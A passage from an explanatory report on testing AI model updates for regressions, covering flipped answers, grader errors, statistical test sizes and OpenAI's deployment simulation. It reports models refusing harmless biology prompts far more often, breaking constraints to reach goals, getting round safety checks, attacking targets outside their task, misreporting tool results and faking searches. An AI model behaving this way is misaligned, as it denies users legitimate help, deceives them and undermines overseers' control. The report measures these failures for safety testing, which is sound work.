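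The idea came from image recognition. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied it to language tasks using BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tuned to classify text. They trained the same model again on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On four tasks, overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but the answers to between 2.3 and 4.2 per cent of all test items went from right to wrong.

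Any retraining can therefore cause some flips, whatever the developer was trying to teach. A developer can find out how many to expect by training the candidate twice with different seeds and comparing the results. With quick methods such as PolicyAlign, the extra run would take little time.

Ma and colleagues studied model updates as a customer would experience them. They used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label comments as toxic or not. They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, and tested the ten resulting updates with four prompts on two datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of the 80 combinations, and in most of those it fell by more than 5 per cent. Overall, 10.9 per cent of individual labels went from right to wrong.

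The same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of one model, accuracy on a set of public comments fell by 9.6 per cent with a simple instruction but rose by 5.1 per cent when the prompt included two examples. A developer should therefore test a candidate with the system prompts that it and its customers use. In discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, toxic comments accounted for 90 per cent of the flips but only 42.5 per cent of the dataset. A moderator relying on the model would therefore have missed more abuse than they would have expected from the overall score.

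In *MUSCLE*, Apple researchers Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent flips during training. They started with open models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, but 10.3 per cent of all items flipped from right to wrong. Their method trains the new model a little further. Where it predicts the wrong next token, training pulls it towards the old model, and elsewhere towards the new model as it was before this extra training.

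This cut negative flips in the Llama update by 40 per cent and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case flips rose slightly. As with other penalties on drift, a developer changing a policy would have to leave out the items whose answers should change.

Echterhoff and colleagues also extended the measure to tasks without a single right answer. They scored both versions' answers and counted a flip whenever the new score was lower. Roughly a third to a half of conversation summaries scored worse after an update. Many of these drops were probably trivial, so a developer should also look at the size of each drop.

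Newer versions of commercial models can also be less safe than older ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent could break a constraint to reach its goal. Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Two of the rises were too large to attribute to chance, one in OpenAI's GPT family and one in xAI's Grok, where the misbehaviour rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent.

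Over-refusal can also rise sharply between versions. *RefusalBench* tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on its 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about 33 per cent of the harmless prompts, and version 4.7 refused 77 per cent. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. All three versions refused every prompt about the most dangerous organisms and toxins, so the extra refusals brought no gain there.

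An outside tester can't be sure that this was a regression. Anthropic may have chosen to be stricter about biology, and the refusals seemed to come from a filter around the model, in which case retraining didn't cause them. Only a developer that recorded the intended changes beforehand can tell a deliberate refusal from an accidental one.

### Trying to predict which answers will regress

A developer in a hurry could check only the answers likely to regress if some warning sign reliably identified them. Sheng and Lu (August 2026) looked for such a sign in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They used six test sets, two each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama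 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger.

Flips were common even when the overall score rose. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, rose by 2.1 points. But the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly wrong, a negative flip rate of 29.3 per cent. Across the five main updates, rates ranged from 2.6 per cent on one set of school mathematics problems to 55.2 per cent on a harder mathematics set. The researchers had each model always pick its most probable token, so a repeat run would give the same flips. In an assistant that picks tokens partly at random, some flips could appear in one run but not in another.

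Sheng and Lu then tested possible warning signs. Some used a single model, such as the probability it gave to its own answer (its confidence). Others compared the two versions, for example by measuring how much the update had changed the probability of a given answer. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that had stayed right, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect sign would score 1.

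On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence was the best predictor, at 0.82 to 0.85. On the harder mathematics set, adding a comparison between versions clearly helped in three of the five updates. It often helped on programming too, but not always. On one programming set, adding the comparison raised the score by 0.22 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.11 for the Mistral update, but that set had only 10 to 17 flips per update, so the individual figures are unreliable.

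These scores also assume that the developer knows which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence can also mislead. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8 per cent of regressions happened on items where the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeat runs.

The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In one of three trials, this repaired five of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two trials showed no net gain, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The fallback would work badly for a policy change, since the old model would apply the old rule.

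None of the six test sets measured refusals or harmful answers, so a warning sign for safety regressions might still exist. Until someone finds one, a developer has little basis for running only part of the suite.

### Grader errors

A suite with thousands of items needs an automatic grader, but graders miss some unsafe answers and wrongly flag some safe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a grader's judgements on 270 answers with those of two safety experts. The grader missed 26 unsafe answers, about 13 per cent of the unsafe total, and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), which studied models that take spoken input, tested its grader on 500 answers. It missed only three unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 43 safe ones, often because they mentioned a dangerous subject.

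Suppose that a fraction v of a model's answers break the rules. If the grader misses a fraction m of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the good answers, the measured rate of violations is

v × (1 − m) + (1 − v) × f

Suppose the grader misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 4 per cent of good answers. If the old model breaks the rules 5 per cent of the time and the new one 3 per cent, the measured rates are 8.3 and 6.6 per cent. Both are too high, but the new model still has the lower rate. If the new model also discusses sensitive subjects more openly, as the new mental-health rule requires, and the grader wrongly flags 8 per cent of its good answers, its measured rate rises to 10.5 per cent. The new model then appears worse than the old one, even though it breaks the rules less often.

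Counts of flips are even more sensitive to grader errors. If both versions answer 1,000 prompts well, a grader that wrongly fails 4 per cent of good answers at random will pass the old answer and fail the new one about 38 times, nearly as many as the 45 real flips in the earlier example. Human reviewers should therefore check the flips before anyone acts on them, which is manageable because flips are far fewer than test items. OpenAI did something similar with Astra's alignment tests. In two of them, one sample each had been flagged at one setting as an attempt to get round a restriction, and manual review found that both were false alarms.

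Graders are much better at recognising refusals than at judging harm. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), two graders agreed 96.2 per cent of the time on whether a model had refused. On whether an answer was harmful, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harm still has to be judged separately, because counting every non-refusal as harmful overstated the success of attacks by a factor of two to three in one set-up and six to sixteen in another.

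*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting open violence. Attacks make grading harder still because they can produce garbled text unlike anything the grader was trained on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders' verdicts with 6,442 human-checked labels and found that correcting the graders' errors could considerably change how effective an attack appeared. A developer should check its grader on a golden set for the new rule, using answers from both the candidate and the old model.

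### Leaked tests and tests built from old failures

A test item can leak into a model's training data, and the model may then answer correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI suspected this had happened with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7 per cent on it, but its best success rate was only 5.5 per cent on an internal version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The internal version counts only working attacks, so leakage probably explains only part of the gap.

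Re-alignment makes test prompts more likely to leak into the training data. When the same model writes both the training prompts and the test prompts from the same policy text, many of the test prompts can be near copies of training prompts. To reduce this risk, a developer can have a different model write the tests, or write them after training ends. For Astra, OpenAI used an attacker model that it hadn't used for the training data to write half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It also built several of its alignment tests after training.

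Tests built from old failures are poor at revealing regressions. The jailbreaks in that fixed set were designed to defeat earlier models, and on the high-risk biology prompts the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8 per cent of them. Astra refused 97.3 per cent. This is strong evidence of improvement, but at most 5.8 per cent of the items could have flipped from right to wrong. To find regressions, the developer needs items that the old model handles well. OpenAI also retests new models on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which helps to catch old weaknesses that come back.

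### When the suite changes between versions

A trivial difference in the test set can affect a release decision. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automatic system that improved a model's safety instructions and rejected any update that made unsafe behaviour more common. The system rejected a sound update because a platform error had lost one test result. The old version had one unsafe answer in 90 and the new one had one in 89, which the system counted as an increase. The researchers then changed the rule to compare the versions only on items with results for both.

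Upgrading the grader can also shift the scores. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that grade search results and counted cases where the old grader matched the human label but the new one didn't. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the rate was only 2.3 per cent with one grading prompt, but another prompt produced much higher rates in nearly every model family. A developer that upgrades its grader mid-cycle may mistake such shifts for changes in the candidate.

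OpenAI's corrections to the Astra system card show that a model's scores can change when the test or its configuration changes. The company published the card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration, and it added results from slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. One of the five measured how often a model tried to get round a safety check that had blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 per cent of runs on the original test and 7.3 per cent on the updated one. Another tempted models to attack a planted target outside their task, and Sol's rate of doing so rose from 55.4 to 59.6 per cent.

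Random variation may account for some of these differences. But if a developer compares an old model's score on the original test with a candidate's score on the updated one, the change in the test alone could create an apparent regression or hide a real one. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the updated tests, so readers can still compare those two models fairly.

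*Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, guards against accidental changes to the test set by storing it with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Editing the file changes the code. In a trial with four versions of a classifier, the tool made 81 comparisons on the same frozen test set and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

When a policy changes, some labels in the test suite have to change with it. The developer can give each edition of the suite a version number and run both the old model and the candidate on the new edition, with the same grader and settings. This roughly doubles the amount of testing and requires keeping the old model available after its replacement is ready.

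## How much a few days of testing can show

The size of a test limits what a developer can conclude from it, however fast it runs. If a candidate model breaks a new rule once in 10,000 answers on average, a test of 1,000 answers has less than a one-in-ten chance of containing a violation. A developer can work out in advance how many answers they need to support each kind of claim, and whether they can collect and check that many in a few days.

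### When the candidate passes every test

Suppose the candidate gives n independent answers and none breaks the rule. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a model gives 1,000 test answers without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 answers without a failure. If one answer fails, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of answers, and the same claim takes about 47,000 answers. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day for an assistant that receives a million such requests daily.

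Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) point out in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

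For a language model, thoroughness depends largely on the grader. If the grader misses 10 per cent of violations, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.9 × n), and the developer needs about 33,000 answers instead of 30,000. False alarms cause more work, because a grader that wrongly flags 4 per cent of good answers will flag about 1,200 of 30,000, and someone has to read those before reporting that there were no violations.

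The bound also applies only to the kind of requests tested. Asking 30,000 different requests once each gives an average, which can hide a few requests that fail often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74.0 per cent produced at least one harmful answer.

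### Estimating rare failures from fewer answers

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure such rates. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If P(y) is the probability of an answer y under the original model and Q(y) its probability under the unsafe version, the estimated failure rate from k answers is

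(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 2,000 times more likely under the unsafe version. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. However, even innocent rewording of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording says little about the next.

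In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They put more of the testing effort into partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

A developer also needs to know about requests it hasn't tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, extrapolates to these from the riskiest requests in a small test. The study converts each request's failure probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests.

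Suppose the worst request in 100 fails once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 tries. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so each tenfold increase in requests adds 0.29. If that trend continues, the score at 100,000 requests is about −1.36, and the worst of them would fail about 2 per cent of the time.

In tests on Claude models, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Developers can use such a forecast as a warning of a problem, but not as proof that a failure rate is below a strict limit. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the test contains.

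### Detecting a rise in failures

To find out whether the new version fails more often than the old one, a developer has to distinguish a real rise from chance. If the versions answer separate sets of prompts and their true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five.

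| Rise in the failure rate | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.015% | 780,000 |

In every row, failures have become half as common again. The rarer they are, the more answers it takes to notice.

Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number. Some prompts are hard for any model, and in separate sets one version may get more of them by chance. With shared prompts, this source of error largely cancels out. In the formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the sum in square brackets shrinks by

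2ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results. If ρ is 0.5, detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent takes about 3,950 shared prompts instead of 7,700 for each version. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15. It would help less with failures that occur almost at random, because the two versions would rarely fail on the same prompts.

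The paired test uses only the flips, meaning the prompts that one version passes and the other fails. Suppose both versions answer 10,000 difficult prompts, and the old one fails 1,000 while the new one fails 1,040. The new version fails 170 that the old one passed, and passes 130 that the old one failed. If neither version were worse, each of these 300 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 170 or more going the wrong way would then be about 1.2 per cent, so this result is good evidence of a real rise in failures. Comparing only the totals, as though each version had answered a different set of prompts, would put the chance of such a gap at about one in six.

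*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test, a one-sided version of McNemar's test, to check models that have been changed to run more efficiently. Rerunning an unchanged model, or moving it to different hardware or software, flipped 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of results, even though the model always picked its most probable token. The test did not flag these cases, but it did detect a real drop in accuracy of only 0.3 percentage points.

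Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving time by dropping questions that never flip when the old model answers them repeatedly. This removed almost half of one large test while keeping most of the flips. Dropping these questions is riskier after retraining, which can change answers the old model gave consistently. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that reliably predicted regressions.

### When the prompts resemble one another

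These calculations assume independent prompts. Test writers often produce groups of similar prompts, such as twenty versions of the same crash-diet request, and a model that fails one will tend to fail the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as large, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

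This limits how much a developer gains by having a model write more prompts. If 780,000 prompts are variations on a few thousand ideas, they won't reveal a rise from 0.01 to 0.015 per cent as reliably as the formula implies.

Testing more prompts doesn't fix grading errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the error from choosing a particular grader and grading prompt stays the same however many items are scored. A developer can correct for this error by having experts label a sample of the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines such a sample with a much larger set of machine-graded answers to estimate the true failure rate, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a sample like this to test whether that rate is below a set limit.

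The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the developer has estimated the grader's errors. In the earlier example, a grader that wrongly flagged 4 per cent of good answers turned a true violation rate of 5 per cent into a measured 8.3 per cent. If the developer knows only that the grader wrongly flags between 3 and 5 per cent of good answers, the true violation rate could be from 3.9 to 6.1 per cent. Estimating the share of good answers wrongly flagged to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 good answers checked by experts.

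### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can easily miss a real regression. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated that the smallest change a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points, depending on the models compared. A developer using such a set could find "no significant difference" after an update that made harmful answers much more common.

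A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence that any worsening is small. Before seeing the results, the developer chooses a margin, the largest rise in failures it will accept. The candidate passes only if

measured rise + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left side is a 95 per cent upper bound on the true rise, and the standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance. For a paired test, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of prompts. The table compares the earlier test with one that has a tenth as many prompts and the same proportion of flips.

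| Prompts | Measured rise | Statistically significant? | Upper bound | Within a margin of 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | No | 1.3 points | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | Yes | 0.7 points | Yes |

Blocking a release only when the rise is statistically significant rewards weak testing. A developer following this rule would release the candidate after the small test and block it after the large one, even though the large test gives better evidence that the damage is limited.

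Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated the two approaches with 32 groups of test items, one of which had become slightly worse than the margin allowed. Releasing the update unless the test detected harm let it through 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for the non-inferiority test. That release would have done little damage, because the drop barely exceeded the margin. But in another calculation, with a noisy test and a drop four times the margin, releasing unless harm was detected still let the model through 56 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for the non-inferiority test.

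The margin largely determines the size of the test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of shared prompts needed when the two versions are in fact equally good:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × share of prompts that flip / margin²

If 3 per cent of prompts give a different result after the change, testing to a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,900 prompts, and testing to half a point takes about 7,400. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

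Strict tests also reject good updates. Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. The proposed updates were on average more accurate than the old model, but there was too little evidence for any of them to pass, so the procedure kept the old model. A developer correcting a dangerous fault may reasonably accept a wider margin on ordinary tasks to release the correction, provided it chooses that margin before seeing the results.

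As with the KL anchor, small permitted losses can add up over several updates, so the developer should also compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version. A margin can help prevent this build-up. *TAME* (2026) tested a system that repeatedly edited its own prompt. Without a margin, the prompt in use was clearly worse than an earlier one at some point in 7 of 10 runs. With a margin of one standard error, this never happened, and the final improvement was about the same.

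### False alarms and repeated attempts

A developer that tests 100 kinds of behaviour separately at the 5 per cent level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4 per cent. Kaplan checked for false alarms by comparing two sets of answers from each of 40 model set-ups. On questions about self-interest, two of the 40 comparisons gave false alarms, showing a difference between sets of answers from the same set-up.

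The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each of the 100 tests then raises an alarm only if the result would occur by chance less than 0.05 per cent of the time. This makes real regressions harder to detect. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent, testers would need about 18,400 answers from each version instead of 7,700. Software such as *evalci* (2026) offers less strict corrections and applies them to every comparison, including any the user might prefer to leave out.

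If automated tests are fast, the developer can also rerun each one that raised an alarm, using fresh prompts. Of five false alarms, only 0.25 would recur on average. The rerun must include enough prompts to detect a real regression, or the developer will dismiss some of those as false alarms too.

Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if the candidate has to pass all of them, because a harmful candidate must still pass the test for the behaviour it has damaged. But this rule risks rejecting good candidates. If a sound candidate has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 32 independent tests, it has only a 19 per cent chance of passing them all.

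Testing many candidates on the same prompts makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. With no correction for the number of attempts, at least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. A developer that retrains after each failed test and retests on the same prompts runs a similar risk, so the final test needs prompts that nobody used to choose or repair the candidate.

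A developer that offers a model both with and without reasoning has to test both settings, which adds to the number of tests. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it answered questions about self-interest roughly as well as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often.

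### What more computing can and cannot speed up

Most automated tests can run at the same time, because they don't depend on one another's results. If two versions of a model each answer 780,000 prompts, they produce 1.56 million answers in total. If each answer takes a minute and 1,000 are generated at once, the job takes 26 hours, or 13 with twice the computing power. Graders can score the answers as they arrive, while simulated attackers test other copies of the candidate.

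Expert review takes much longer. In the examples above, experts would check 1,500 answers to measure the grader's errors, plus 1,200 flagged answers and 300 flips. At five minutes each, these 3,000 answers would take 250 hours, more than five people can do in a five-day week. The developer could bring in more reviewers, but they would have to learn the new policy and agree on how to apply it before their labels were useful.

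More outside testers can try more ideas at once, but each still needs time to learn how the candidate model behaves, and a tester's second attack often depends on what they learned from the first. Automated attackers can go through many such rounds in a day, though they may miss the same weaknesses as the people who designed them.

Some effects on users take weeks to appear. A person may gradually come to rely on a flattering assistant, or stop checking its medical advice after a month of good answers. Testing a model with 10,000 people for one day can't show what happens to one person over a month. Simulations don't remove this limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations designed to detect new misbehaviour in as few as 0.003 per cent of answers, but they regenerated only one reply at a time, so users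 could not react to the new reply.

### A five-day schedule

The following schedule is an example for a change such as the new mental-health rule. It assumes the developer has already trained a candidate model, written the tests, set the margins, and recruited seven expert reviewers and some outside testers.

| Day | Automated work | Human work | Left unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both versions answer the regression suite. Sampling of 33,000 answers on the new rule begins. | Experts start labelling answers to check the grader. Outside testers get access. | Behaviour that no test covers |
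| 2 | Simulated attacks. Tests with reasoning on and off, in several languages and with customers' system prompts. | Experts read the flips and flagged answers. | Most combinations of settings, and failures too rare for the sample |
| 3 | Repeats of every alarm on fresh prompts. | Experts continue reading. Policy staff decide borderline cases. | Rises too small for the repeats to detect |
| 4 | Tests based on the outside testers' first findings. | Outside testers develop their attacks further. | Attacks that take longer than four days to find |
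| 5 | Final comparison with the margins set in advance. | Senior staff read the evidence and decide. | Effects on users that develop over weeks |

With enough chips, all the automated work planned for the first two days could start on the first morning. Later automated tests depend on earlier results or on what people find. Cutting the schedule to three days would therefore mostly reduce expert reading and outside testing.

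The schedule also leaves no time for a repair. If an outside tester finds a serious fault on day 4 and the developer retrains the model, the first three days of tests will have been on a different model. The automated tests can run again overnight on fresh prompts, but the experts have to read a new set of flips, and the outside testers have one day left to learn how the new candidate behaves.

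## Testing on replayed user conversations

Most of the tests described so far use prompts that a person or a model wrote for the test, so they cover only what the writer thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a test built from real user conversations. The developer takes past conversations with the current model, removes the last reply from each and has the candidate model write a new one. The developer then uses the share of new replies that break a rule to forecast how often the candidate will break it after release.

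### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the method, divide it into five steps.

1. Sample. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. Regenerate. The candidate writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
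4. Estimate. The team adds any important discoveries to its list, settles on a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and counts. If 20 of 200,000 replies break a rule, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
5. Check. After release, the same graders score the new model's real replies, and the team compares the rates with its forecasts.

For example, a user might spend ten messages planning a driving holiday and then write, "I had a panic attack on the motorway last week, so keep the days short." Someone writing tests for the new mental-health rule probably wouldn't think to put that message in a conversation about travel, but a random sample of several hundred thousand conversations may well include something like it.

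Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. A GPT-5 model graded the replies.

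### What the simulations predicted

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and used models' scores on them in its release decisions. The prompts covered nine of the 20 categories. Over three updates, the real rate of misbehaviour in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

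Thirteen cases is a small sample, and extremism accounts for much of the gap. Every model passed all the difficult prompts in that category, so those prompts predicted no change in any of the three updates, and the researchers counted all three predictions as misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The extremism result still matters, because a test that every model passes can't detect a rise. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the larger changes.

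The method also predicts the rates themselves. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
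| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best result is in the top row, where the forecast was within 5 per cent of the new rate of false reports about tools, which had tripled.

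### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would do better than this, and the GPT-5.4 results did not support it. The simulation was closer to the true rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this difference before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change. But a developer that relies on a forecast of no change will never get a warning of a problem from it, so a simulation may be worth running even if it is no more accurate on average.

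The largest error was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast was below GPT-5.2's rate, so a developer relying on it would have expected the problem to shrink, but it tripled.

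The team also made the forecasts in the table after GPT-5.4 was in use. It had filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed those forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Only the first set could have informed the release, and it didn't beat either the no-change forecast or the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin. The second set beat the difficult prompts, but only narrowly after the team corrected a mistake that had made those prompts look less accurate.

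The search for new misbehaviour has succeeded once. The researchers went back to GPT-5.1, ran their audit on a simulated deployment, and found calculator hacking, which OpenAI had not known about before that release. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so there was nothing for the simulation to have missed. Finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence that the audit would find a rarer or subtler one.

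### Tracing the errors

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations have changed since the developer took its sample, or because the simulated setting differs from the live one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own conversations. Let A be the original forecast, made from GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate in this second simulation, and C the real rate. Then

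A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A/B measures the effect of using older conversations, since A and B use the same model and simulated setting. B/C measures the effect of the setting, since B and C use the same model and kind of conversation. The two errors can cancel. If A/B is 2 and B/C is 0.5, A equals C and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the live one. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspected that the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the live product's, and they have since changed that software.

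Using older conversations caused smaller errors, but rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI worked around part of the problem by also simulating the old model, GPT-5.5. If the simulated setting halves the rate of misbehaviour for both models, their ratio is still correct. The GPT-5.6 system card predicts about the same amount of forbidden content as GPT-5.5 produced, apart from a rise in sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and a fall in bad mental-health answers from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI also compared the GPT-5.5 simulation with that model's real conversations,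 and the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour.

The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. Given the earlier 21-fold error, this is reassuring only if the improved simulation can reproduce the behaviour in a model known to show it. GPT-5.1 would be a good model for that test.

### Evaluation awareness

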